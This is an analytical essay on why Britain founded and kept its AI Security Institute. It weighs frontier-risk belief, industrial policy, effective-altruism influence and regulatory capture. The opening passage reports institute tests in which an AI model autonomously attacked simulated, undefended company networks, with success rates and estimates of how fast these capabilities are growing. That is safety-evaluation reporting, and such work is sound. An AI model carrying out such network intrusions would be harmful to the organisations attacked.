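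The networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had been given network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The Zero Energy test later that year was meant to find out.

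A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three out of ten. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply those abilities by almost three and the second by almost six. The models of spring 2026 improved faster than even the February estimate, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

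None of this can show what Sunak believed in 2023. According to AISI, the best models available in early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Sunak founded the institute when there were few dangerous capabilities for it to find, relying on a forecast that has since held up well for cyberattacks.

The tests are better evidence of why governments kept paying for them. A ministry that wanted a showpiece could have bought something cheaper than a 32-step network and specialists to run it. According to the New York Times, AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. A desire for prestige does not explain this private research, but rivalry with other states could.

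Sunak also wanted a shared account of the science, modelled on the reports of the UN's climate panel, and this became the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, with an international panel to advise him, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared in May 2024 under Sunak, and the first full one in January 2025 under Starmer. The report is fairly weak evidence that Sunak was concerned about the risks, because a host seeking prestige might well have commissioned it too. He took some risk, since an independent chair could have concluded that ministers were exaggerating, but Bengio already sat on the taskforce's advisory board, so Sunak had a fair idea of what he would get.

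### The law that did not come

One objection is that ministers who believed a model might help someone build a biological weapon should not have left companies free to refuse a test. Kyle raised this objection himself in 2023, when he was Labour's technology spokesman in opposition. Responding to the Bletchley Declaration, he called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned the public of threats to "our way of life" and then declined to rush. Kyle wanted binding requirements on the companies.

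Sunak's government shifted a little in February 2024. It predicted that all countries would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but thought its existing regulators were enough for now. Labour's manifesto that summer promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, in which the new government announced its plans for legislation, repeated the promise in softer words.

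No bill followed. Once in office, Kyle argued for "a bit of sense of humility" towards companies that spend more on innovation than the entire British state does. In January 2025 Starmer promised a British approach that would "test AI long before we regulate". In September 2026 more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

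Even when Burnham gave his warning that November, he proposed no bill on frontier AI. The law he promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, protects the likely victims of an attack by toughening security rules for essential services such as health and energy and making them report serious attacks within 24 hours. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted the same month that AISI still relied on voluntary access, which the White House had interrupted that autumn.

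Sunak answered that governments needed to understand AI before they wrote rules for it. This was a fair point for a department with only one frontier AI specialist. But in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's view "overly bleak" and pointed to a great deal of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. Researchers knew less about the weapons risks that most concerned Sunak. Even so, the European Union, with much the same knowledge, agreed a law by March 2024 that put extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

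Sunak's answer has also become less convincing, because by 2026 the government had more than 100 specialists and three years of test results. Parliament could have passed some rules even without that knowledge. It does not have to know what a test will find to require the test, and such a law would have given ministers more of the knowledge they said they lacked.

A better defence of the missing law is that Britain is a small market. Ritchie and colleagues, who favour regulation, acknowledge that companies might withdraw from Britain rather than accept requirements they do not already meet. Leaving the EU would be expensive because its market is large. If a British law drove OpenAI away, AISI could end up with fewer models to test than it gets by asking for access. Ritchie and colleagues also suggest that Labour may have delayed its bill for fear of losing overseas investment, as one would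 expect if the government's motive were industrial policy. A minister could easily have worried about losing both models to test and investment. The missing law does show that the government did not put frontier risk above everything else.

### The influence of effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many of them came to see human extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, and wealthy supporters have paid for research on it. In 2023 Politico reported that people and organisations with ties to the movement were shaping Sunak's plans for AI. On this view, the British government adopted its concern about frontier risk from a small, well-funded group.

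Hogarth's first progress report lends the objection some support. His advisory board included Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Centre to work on keeping AI under human control. The taskforce hired researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, and worked with both organisations as partners or collaborators. These organisations specialise in catastrophic risks from AI. When Sunak quoted the extinction statement in October as the view of the world's leading experts, his taskforce was already working with the Center for AI Safety, which had published it. A minister in this position may mistake one argument heard several times for several independent warnings.

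He did have other advisers. The board also included the head of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and a senior family doctor. The taskforce's partners included a cybersecurity firm and a group that studied the social effects of AI. The intelligence agencies wrote their own assessment of the risks.

Where someone got a belief does not show whether they hold it sincerely. People learn most of what they know about medicine or the climate from specialists, who usually chose their field because they thought it mattered. The objection also assumes that Sunak was sincere, because his advisers would not have influenced him if he had only pretended to believe them.

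The objection does bear on whether the belief was well founded. If funders pay mainly for researchers who already think AI is dangerous, and those researchers then advise a minister, he may be more worried than if he had heard from as many sceptics, even though nobody has lied to him. Martin gives an example from his own field. Ten or twenty years ago, governments mistakenly but in good faith warned of a "Cyber 9/11". While preparing for it, they neglected the flaws in ordinary software that let criminals and spies steal data every day.

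AISI's survival under three prime ministers is also less independent evidence than it looks, because some of the people stayed, and each new prime minister has heard about the danger partly from the people whose job is to study it. Hogarth still chairs the institute. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also Starmer's adviser on AI, and AISI's letter helped to alarm Burnham.

Test results offer some protection against this. AISI publishes Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, and several other national institutes use it. Whether a model takes over a simulated network doesn't depend on the tester's views about extinction. But a prime minister still has to judge how much to worry about a success on an undefended network, and his advisers' outlook can still influence that judgement.

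## Attracting investment and building a national AI industry

Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen domestic industries, using tools such as subsidies, tax credits, public purchasing and favourable rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies' power, applies the term to governments' use of investment, regulation or public spending to strengthen their country's position in AI. Weak regulation can be part of such a policy, and the institute finds that the two often go together.

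Safety work might help a country's economy, although an institute that tests models is an unlikely tool of industrial policy because it produces nothing for sale. People who trust AI may start using it sooner, companies and researchers may prefer a country whose government understands their work, and testing could become an industry that sells its services abroad. A minister could have founded an institute for any of these reasons and been wrong about the economics, but ministers are less likely to have counted on a benefit for which their own advisers found little evidence.

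### Sunak's speech to the technology industry

Sunak opened London Tech Week on 12 June 2023, less than five months before the Bletchley summit. According to the published text of *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023), he said that his goal was to make Britain the best country in the world to start, grow and invest in technology businesses, and that growing the economy was one of his five priorities. He promised a favourable tax system, competitive visas and easier rules for listing on the stock market.

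He turned to AI safety only after this. He confirmed that Britain would host the summit and announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access to their models for safety research. He also said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. He closed by describing his whole strategy for safe AI as part of how Britain would become the best country for technology.

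A prime minister could hardly state the industrial-policy reading more plainly than that. The UK government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* (2023), the press release for the speech, also put economic growth first. But Sunak gave the June speech to founders and investors, and when he spoke to the general public in October, he began with the dangers. Stephenson Harwood's *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023) even interpreted the June speech as a further step away from putting innovation first. It would also be strange to ask companies for access to unreleased models if the only aim were to attract them.

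Little of the money Sunak cited in the speech was new. He presented the taskforce's existing £100 million as the largest sum any government was devoting to AI safety. He described £900 million for computing and £2.5 billion for quantum technology as money the government was already investing. The computing and quantum funding together came to 34 times the taskforce's budget.

It is hard to show that safety work brought any company to Britain. Sunak mentioned Google's decision to combine its AI research under Demis Hassabis, the British head of Google DeepMind, but DeepMind had started in London in 2010 and Google had bought it in 2014, long before Britain had a safety institute. Microsoft is a better candidate, since it announced a £2.5 billion investment in Britain on 30 November 2023, four weeks after the Bletchley summit. The AI Now Institute connects this pledge with the British government's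 spending of nearly $1.5 billion on computing, about half the amount Microsoft pledged. A company choosing where to build data centres has a more obvious reason to care about public investment in computing than about who tests its models. Crediting the summit would require evidence that Microsoft would have spent less or gone elsewhere without it.

Attracting American companies can also conflict with building a British industry. In the AI Now collection, Matt Davies argues that Britain's public supercomputer offers "a fantasy of independence" while the country still depends on Silicon Valley's money and infrastructure. Ian Hogarth, the head of the taskforce, had asked whether Britain should buy DeepMind back from Google.

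### Does testing make people readier to use AI?

The argument that safety builds trust, and trust speeds adoption, is older than the British government's concern about frontier risk. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Theresa May's government promised in its 2017 Industrial Strategy to lead the world in safe and ethical AI, and so give confidence to citizens and businesses. Starmer's government extended the argument to the most capable models. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* justified the promised law on frontier models partly on the grounds that it would drive trust and adoption. The one-year update to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* said that Britain would succeed only if people were confident that AI was safe.

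*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a paper for the London think tank the Social Market Foundation, gives driverless cars as an example. It cites research in which 93% of Americans had concerns about the cars, above all about safety, and these concerns were a major reason for slow growth forecasts. Few people would dispute that fear can hold back a product, but it is less clear that a government can remove the fear by testing.

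The government had commissioned an estimate of this effect before it founded AISI. In *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance*, written in May 2022, the consultancy Frontier Economics modelled how regulation would affect sales of AI products. It found very little independent evidence on how much regulation raises consumers' trust, so it based its assumptions on interviews with experts and businesses. On a five-point scale of trust, it assumed that making companies tell people more about their AI systems would add half a point, and that checking whether high-risk systems met the rules would add nothing because most people would never hear of the checks.

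The consultants multiplied each change by the share of the market it would affect and averaged the results. They estimated that trust would rise by 0.08 points under a central set of rules and by 0.13 under a design that relied on existing regulators. They then used a study of online shopping to estimate the effect on sales. People's intention to buy AI products would rise by 0.38% under the first design and 0.81% under the second.

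Averaging understates the effect, because a measure that does nothing for trust lowers the average even though it would not make anybody trust AI less. Under the central rules, the six weighted changes add up to 0.485 points, and dividing by six gives 0.08. Adding the changes instead would make the effect about six times as large. If buying intentions rose in proportion, they would go up by about 2.3%, which is still modest. In the published model, greater trust made up for only part of the revenue that regulation cost the industry.

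The model covered regulation, not voluntary testing, and it predates ChatGPT. Still, the assumption that checks can't reassure people who never hear of them applies directly to AISI, which keeps much of its research private.

Businesses also give other reasons for not using AI. DSIT had two research firms survey businesses for its *AI Adoption Research*. One of them, Technopolis Group, reports that the main barriers were that companies saw no need for AI or lacked the skills to use it, though many also mentioned ethical concerns, cost and unclear regulation. The national statistics office published a separate analysis of business surveys in July 2026. The Next Web (2026) concluded from the office's data that companies were held back less often by fear than by a lack of the internal data they needed to act with confidence.

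Members of the public want independent checks on AI. In focus groups for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), 35 people discussed what would make them trust AI, and they would not have trusted checks done only by a profit-making developer. This is a fair argument for a public tester, but the participants worried about problems such as wrong diagnoses, lost jobs and less human contact, whereas AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A minister who cared only about adoption would probably have had the testers check the products people encounter in hospitals, banks and job applications.

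A defender of the trust argument could reply that one AI-assisted catastrophe would frighten people away from all AI, as a single reactor accident can turn a country against nuclear power. That reply has some force, but it requires the minister to believe that such a catastrophe could happen, which is the main premise of the frontier-risk reading.

### Testing as an industry

AI assurance is the business of measuring whether AI systems can be trusted and showing the results to customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that an AI assurance industry has grown up around AISI and the Bletchley summit, creating 12,500 jobs and adding more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They say the British industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

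The government's figures do not support the connection with AISI. They come from a study of the whole British assurance market that DSIT commissioned from Frontier Economics. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, the consultancy's summary of the study, reports a count of 524 firms. The largest group was 225 AI developers. Only 84 firms specialised in assurance, and they produced about a third of the value. The count left out non-profits and research institutes, so it probably excludes the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri name as part of AISI's circle.

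The date is also wrong. In DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the minister for AI gave the projection as £18.8 billion by 2035, but only if Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The table compares the estimates. Value added is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy from others to produce it, so it is smaller than sales.

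| Estimate | What it measures | Who produced it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.01 billion; 12,572 employees | Value added and jobs in British AI assurance in 2024 | Frontier Economics for DSIT | Economic analysis of 524 firms |
| £6.53 billion | Value added in 2035 | Frontier Economics for DSIT | Continues roughly the growth rate of the previous five years |
| £18.8 billion | Value added in 2035 | DSIT | Assumes that Britain overcomes the barriers to adopting AI |
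| £18 billion | Sales in 2030 | Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways | Gives Britain 8.5% of a forecast world market of $276 billion |

The British AI assurance market would have to grow by about 18% a year from 2024 to reach £6.53 billion, and by about 30% a year to reach £18.8 billion. The larger sum is more than the £11.8 billion the entire British AI sector contributed in 2024, according to DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, although that sector had doubled in a year. The government's case is also somewhat circular, because ministers expect assurance to speed up the adoption of AI and faster adoption to create the demand for assurance.

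The think-tank estimate depends on a bolder assumption, that the world market will more than double every year for seven years, from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways took both figures from Juniper Ventures, then assumed that Britain would win the same share as it had of the cybersecurity market in 2022. They were making a case for public funding, and they acknowledged that the return was difficult to predict.

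All of these estimates came after AISI was founded, so they cannot have persuaded Sunak to found it. The government was already interested in a private assurance industry in 2021, when its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a roadmap to one, as Ritchie and colleagues mention. Sunak set up AISI separately from the centre, which suggests that building that industry was not his main aim. When DSIT decided in 2024 to do more for assurance firms, it gave most of the work to the centre's successor and asked AISI to collaborate. The government's fund for new assurance methods, announced in 2025, is worth £11 million, about a sixth of what AISI spends in a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support the industry, but they accept that ministers would first have to widen its remit.

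Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also explain that regulation would benefit an assurance industry because companies buy more assurance when the law requires it. Emissions standards brought investment into climate technology in the same way, and the EU AI Act is already creating customers for assurance. A government that wanted to export AI testing therefore had a commercial reason to pass the law on frontier models that British ministers kept putting off. AISI's free tests may also take work away from private testers. The delay in legislating is much more consistent with wanting to attract AI developers than with wanting to sell assurance.

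### France and India

The AI Now Institute argues that governments have pursued national competitiveness in AI without a clear account of how the public would benefit. Governments often describe the policy in more generous terms, such as making AI "democratic". One of the institute's examples is the pilot of an American programme to give researchers access to computing power, in which the government invited AI companies to donate resources through a shared marketplace. The institute argues that such schemes leave the public dependent on the same companies. It wants citizens to debate what AI is for before governments spend money promoting it.

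France fits this account well. Before hosting the Paris summit, the French government had set aside over €1 billion for public supercomputers and was seeking €7 billion of private investment in AI. France also joined Germany and Italy in arguing that strict rules on foundation models in the EU AI Act would make Europe less competitive. Reports linked their position to lobbying by European AI companies, including the French firm Mistral. In February 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in Mistral, which weakened the argument that looser rules would protect Europe's independence.

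India's government instead built digital platforms that private companies could use, and a public computing facility called AIRAWAT that offers start-ups access at below-market prices. Jyoti Panday and Mila Samdub, writing in the AI Now collection, credit the platforms with creating a profitable domestic market but warn of significant harm to citizens' rights.

These policies show that France and India wanted AI industries before they hosted summits, but not that either country hosted a summit for that purpose. Investment announced at a summit is weak evidence of that motive because the total can include public money, companies' own plans, and promises made months earlier. France was already seeking investors, so some of those who committed money around the Paris summit might have done so without it.

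An announced total can include much less new public money, as a small British example shows. On 20 February 2026, as the New Delhi summit closed, ministers said that AISI's Alignment Project would now have £27 million. The fund had over £15 million when AISI launched it the previous summer, so less than £12 million was new. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft and others also contributed, so at most about £6 million was new public money.

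### Paying for research with little to sell

The Alignment Project also counts against the industrial-policy explanation, because its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. A government that wanted to build a British industry would normally keep its subsidies at home. Ministers nevertheless justified the fund by citing public confidence in AI and "national renewal".

Some of this research could make money. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways include alignment among the technologies that Britain could sell, and customers will pay more for a system that reliably does what they ask. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon are much harder to profit from, because the buyer of an AI office assistant gains almost nothing from them and the people they protect are not customers.

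Supporters of safety work often answer that safety and growth are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Sunak's June speech relied on this idea. If he believed it, his warnings were consistent with his sales pitch, and there is no need to decide which was his real motive. But ministers who used safety as a pretext for attracting investment would have made the same speech. If safety work stopped helping the economy, ministers who saw the two as complements would still pay for some of it, while those who needed a pretext would stop.

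AISI keeps some of its research secret, and research that nobody hears about cannot reassure the public or impress investors. It has also published alarming results, such as a model taking over a simulated company network. Such results are poor advertising for a technology the government wants people to adopt, although a tester that only ever reported good news would soon lose its credibility. Both practices are easier to explain if ministers, or at least the officials they put in charge, wanted the work for its own sake. Britain's lack of a law on frontier models is evidence against this, because such a law, unlike the testing, might have reduced investment in Britain.

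British ministers had little need for a pretext at home because they pursued industrial policy openly. The International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026) describes a £500 million programme to build up British AI companies, and Computer Weekly quotes the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, as wanting to support "strategic national champions". A pretext would have been more useful abroad, because foreign leaders might attend a summit on preventing a catastrophe but have no reason to attend one on bringing jobs to London. The suspicion that safety was a pretext is therefore more plausible for the summits than for the institute.

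## Favouring the established AI companies

Critics who allege capture say the leading AI companies steered governments towards summits and institutes that suited the companies. These critics do not all mean the same thing, and some versions of the claim have much better evidence than others.

The idea comes from economics. In *The theory of economic regulation*, the Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and benefits most from it, contrary to the common view that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Because governments can compel people and companies cannot, an industry with political influence will ask the state to keep new competitors out. A cash subsidy would be worth less to the industry, because new companies would enter to claim a share.

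Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations could carry only 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served just one could carry 14,000. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, but only a truck running between stations competed with the trains.

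Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but the idea is now closely tied to his name. Later writers widened the idea, because an industry can also gain from weak rules or from none.

In AI policy, capture could take three forms. Companies may seek rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Officials may come to share the companies' view of the problem, even if nobody asks them for a favour. Or a public body may depend on companies for access, staff or money, and so avoid upsetting them.

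### What counts as proof

Stigler thought analysts should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that method because almost any policy benefits somebody. They compare many claims of capture to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The argument gives the police good reason to question the son, but it isn't enough evidence to convict him.

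In their definition, an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, in terms that other people could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
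3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A letter from 1892 illustrates how hard it is to prove that an industry has captured its regulator. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that put railways under a federal commission's supervision. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that with age it would come to see things as the railways did. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. Critics of voluntary AI testing fear a similar arrangement, and they also have to show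 that it came about.

The standard will miss some real cases, since companies do much of their lobbying in private. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, offers one reason why they might be. She studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, and argues that organisations that fail to get what they want from a regulator use the word "captured" differently from those that succeed.

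For AI, even the public interest is hard to define. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked policy experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and they named 14 different goals. Kevin Wei held the 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were American, but three interviews were with experts on EU policy and one was with an expert at a British think tank. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

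Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The study came before the Seoul summit and contains little about safety institutes. It is better evidence of what AI companies generally want from governments, and how they try to get it.

### Rules that would burden rivals

The best-known accusation concerns open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that talk of catastrophe served large companies that did not want to compete with open models.

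Such a strategy could work. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but a developer that has published the weights can do neither. A law that made developers responsible for whatever people did with their models could therefore put an end to open models. Complying with rules also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If a licence cost, say, £5 million, a company with sales of £1 billion would spend 0.5% of its revenue on it, while a company with sales of £10 million would spend half.

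The accusers had interests of their own. Meta was publishing the weights of its models when LeCun made the charge. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some capture accusations from people in the industry, including statements by LeCun and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make either the accusation or the companies' warnings false.

The results are stronger evidence against this explanation. No licensing rule that would shut out rivals followed the summits. The EU's law sets a computing threshold, so its extra duties fall on the leading developers and spare most newcomers. Interviewees told Wei that companies had pushed to weaken this law by raising the threshold and widening an exemption for open-source models. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded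 Mistral, a French developer of open models, and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it.

Carpenter and Moss call cases like these, in which an industry weakens the rules or their enforcement, *corrosive capture*. Most of Wei's interviewees feared this outcome. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them thought this concern did not apply. One argued that developers had no market to defend because their products were not yet a commercial success. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

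Both arguments have weaknesses. Anthropic's valuation has risen sharply since then, so it now has a lot to protect. A start-up that can adapt an open model does not have to pay for a training run on that scale, so a rule against open models would still hurt smaller competitors.

A historical argument is more persuasive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, and its case would be stronger if technology companies had a record of using regulators to exclude competitors. Yet it says the industry has been remarkably unlikely to lobby for barriers to competitors in recent decades. Large technology companies have more often turned existing rules to their advantage.

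By 2026 the established companies were openly divided over open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 24 July that defended open models and warned against leaving advanced AI to a few providers. Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies signed it, including Amazon and Nvidia. OpenAI signed later. Several of these companies sell chips or computing power, so they make money when people run open models.

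Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it said it had never called for a ban on open models, but it asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. A crackdown would protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators, but the request also fits the company's stated fear of what authoritarian governments might do with powerful AI.

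On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A slowdown at the frontier would restrain the leading companies first and give their rivals time to catch up, which counts against the suspicion that the leaders are trying to preserve their lead. This evidence shows that the large companies do not share a single interest in suppressing open models, though it does not show what they wanted in 2023, and OpenAI may have changed its mind since then.

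### Officials who share the companies' view

An industry can also influence regulators without lobbying for any particular rule. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture and used the idea to explain how American financial regulators behaved before the crisis of 2007–2009. ProMarket, an economics publication, quotes his argument that the financial industry seems to have convinced regulators that deregulation was good for the public. Kwak thought officials were more likely to adopt a position when it came from people they saw as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle.

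Officials who know little about a technology are especially open to influence from the established companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that these officials recognise their ignorance and look for experts, but the experts work for the dominant companies and have interests of their own. Sunak's science department had only one frontier AI specialist around the time he met the heads of three leading laboratories in May 2023.

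Wei showed his interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the most common answers.

| Route of influence | What it involves | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
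| Academic capture | Paying for research or supplying the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information about models, or releasing only what helps the company | 9 |
| Status | Relying on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |

These counts reflect the opinions of a small sample, and the list may have prompted some of those opinions. The counts show which routes experts consider important, but not how far any route changed policy. No interviewee suggested that officials identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance.

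The examples of agenda-setting are more useful than the counts. The British interviewee said that companies hold workshops for policymakers to shape which AI harms they see as most important. The interviewee added that treating AI policy as a technical subject leaves specialists to handle a political question in which many groups have a stake. An ethics researcher complained that attention to text and image generation lets military, police and surveillance uses escape scrutiny.

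More than 100 organisations and individuals made a similar complaint about Bletchley in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. They called the summit a closed event about the speculative risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted ministers to deal with harms that people already suffer, such as being fired by an algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants and discredited forms of predictive policing.

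Places were scarce, as the letter said. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, said that only 100 people would be invited because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. But the government chose the venue, and its size does not explain who got the places. TechInformed's *Tech leaders challenge UK PM Rishi Sunak ahead of AI summit* reported that technology leaders also wrote to Sunak that week, asking him to include smaller AI companies.

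At least one critic, Amba Kak, the head of the AI Now Institute, attended both days. On the second day she told government leaders and company executives that they were at risk of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", according to *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023).

The guest list is consistent with regulatory capture, but it is weak evidence of it. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a host who sincerely feared those models would have invited the same companies. The lack of unions and small companies in the discussions of what governments should do is better evidence. Developers know more than anyone else about how their models work, but that doesn't give them special authority over public policy.

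Deepak P. (2024) goes further in *AI Safety*, interpreting technology bosses' enthusiasm as a sign that safety, as governments now use the word, does not threaten the companies' dominance and may make harmful products look respectable. The paper adds that the American executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety results with the government but not with the public. This interpretation may be correct, but it infers a purpose from a benefit, a step that Carpenter and Moss reject. Company heads might also support safety work because they are worried about their own models.

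The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are better evidence that governments absorbed the companies' approach. Each signatory promised a framework for managing risks but decides for itself what level of risk would be intolerable, so it can set a threshold that will never require it to stop. The approach also came from companies, as Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in 2023. A few months before Seoul, some of Wei's interviewees worried that such policies, and companies' voluntary promises to the White House, were setting the agenda for regulation.

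A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want governments to turn their existing practices into regulation, which would spare them new costs while their competitors had to catch up. The Seoul commitments cannot give large companies this advantage because they bind only the companies that signed them.

It is also hard to show that the commitments harmed the public. People are probably better off with published frameworks than with none, but worse off than if a law set the thresholds. A critic who calls this capture would have to show that the companies' commitments prevented such a law. After the Seoul summit, Labour promised binding rules for the leading developers in Britain, so the commitments had not taken legislation off the agenda there, although no bill followed.

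Ministers' fears also came from outside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, none of whom ran an AI company, were giving similar warnings. The companies also disagreed with one another, since Meta's representatives at Bletchley were among the optimists.

If the large companies do share a message, it is that regulation does harm. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the industry interferes with AI law and oversight. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the dominant narratives were that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape". Sunak's refusal to rush into legislation was much closer to this message than his warnings about extinction were. But his government had already argued in March 2023 that it was too early for rules on foundation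 models, so the meeting with the laboratory heads two months later cannot explain his reluctance.

### An institute that needs the companies

AISI cannot test a model before release unless the developer agrees. Press reports in 2024 described companies as slow to grant this access, although Sunak had announced in June 2023 that three leading laboratories would provide it. Their slowness counts against the idea that the institute was the companies' project, since they would have had good reason to hurry if they had wanted it mainly as a source of official approval. It also shows that they could keep a government waiting, as Anthropic did for 17 days in 2026, reportedly after a request from the White House. In the United States, CAISI's job includes working with the companies, because it is the industry's main point of contact with the government on testing.

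An institute in this position might be lenient with the companies. AISI's published results show little sign of this, because it has reported weaknesses in every leading model it has tested. This is good evidence of independence, but not conclusive, because a weakness that all the models share gives customers no reason to switch to a rival.

The timing of publication is less clear. AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the model went on sale. The delay may have suited OpenAI, but AISI may have needed the time to check its work. It published its results for Claude Mythos Preview while the public had no access to the model. But even an alarming result can help a company. When AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done what no earlier model could, it gave Anthropic independent confirmation that its model was ahead.

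Staff are another possible source of dependence. AISI has recruited from the laboratories because few people elsewhere have worked on frontier models. One of Wei's interviewees compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, and thought few credible experts had no ties to the industry and would not look for a job in it after leaving government. Testers who hope for such a job have a reason to be lenient with companies that might hire them.

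Most of the examples Wei and colleagues collected involve people moving from government to industry. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader in the US Senate, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Researchers who leave a lab for AISI usually take a large pay cut, which makes it less likely that they came to help their old employer, but they may still bring its assumptions with them. The former congressional staffer told Wei that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. This could be because industry has influenced them or because experts recognise a bad rule.

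AI companies help fund AISI's work through the Alignment Project. OpenAI's £5.6 million made up about a fifth of the fund in February 2026, and the UK government lists a Google DeepMind research scientist on the project's advisory board. Much of the research the project funds would be useful to the companies, which might otherwise have had to pay for more of it themselves.

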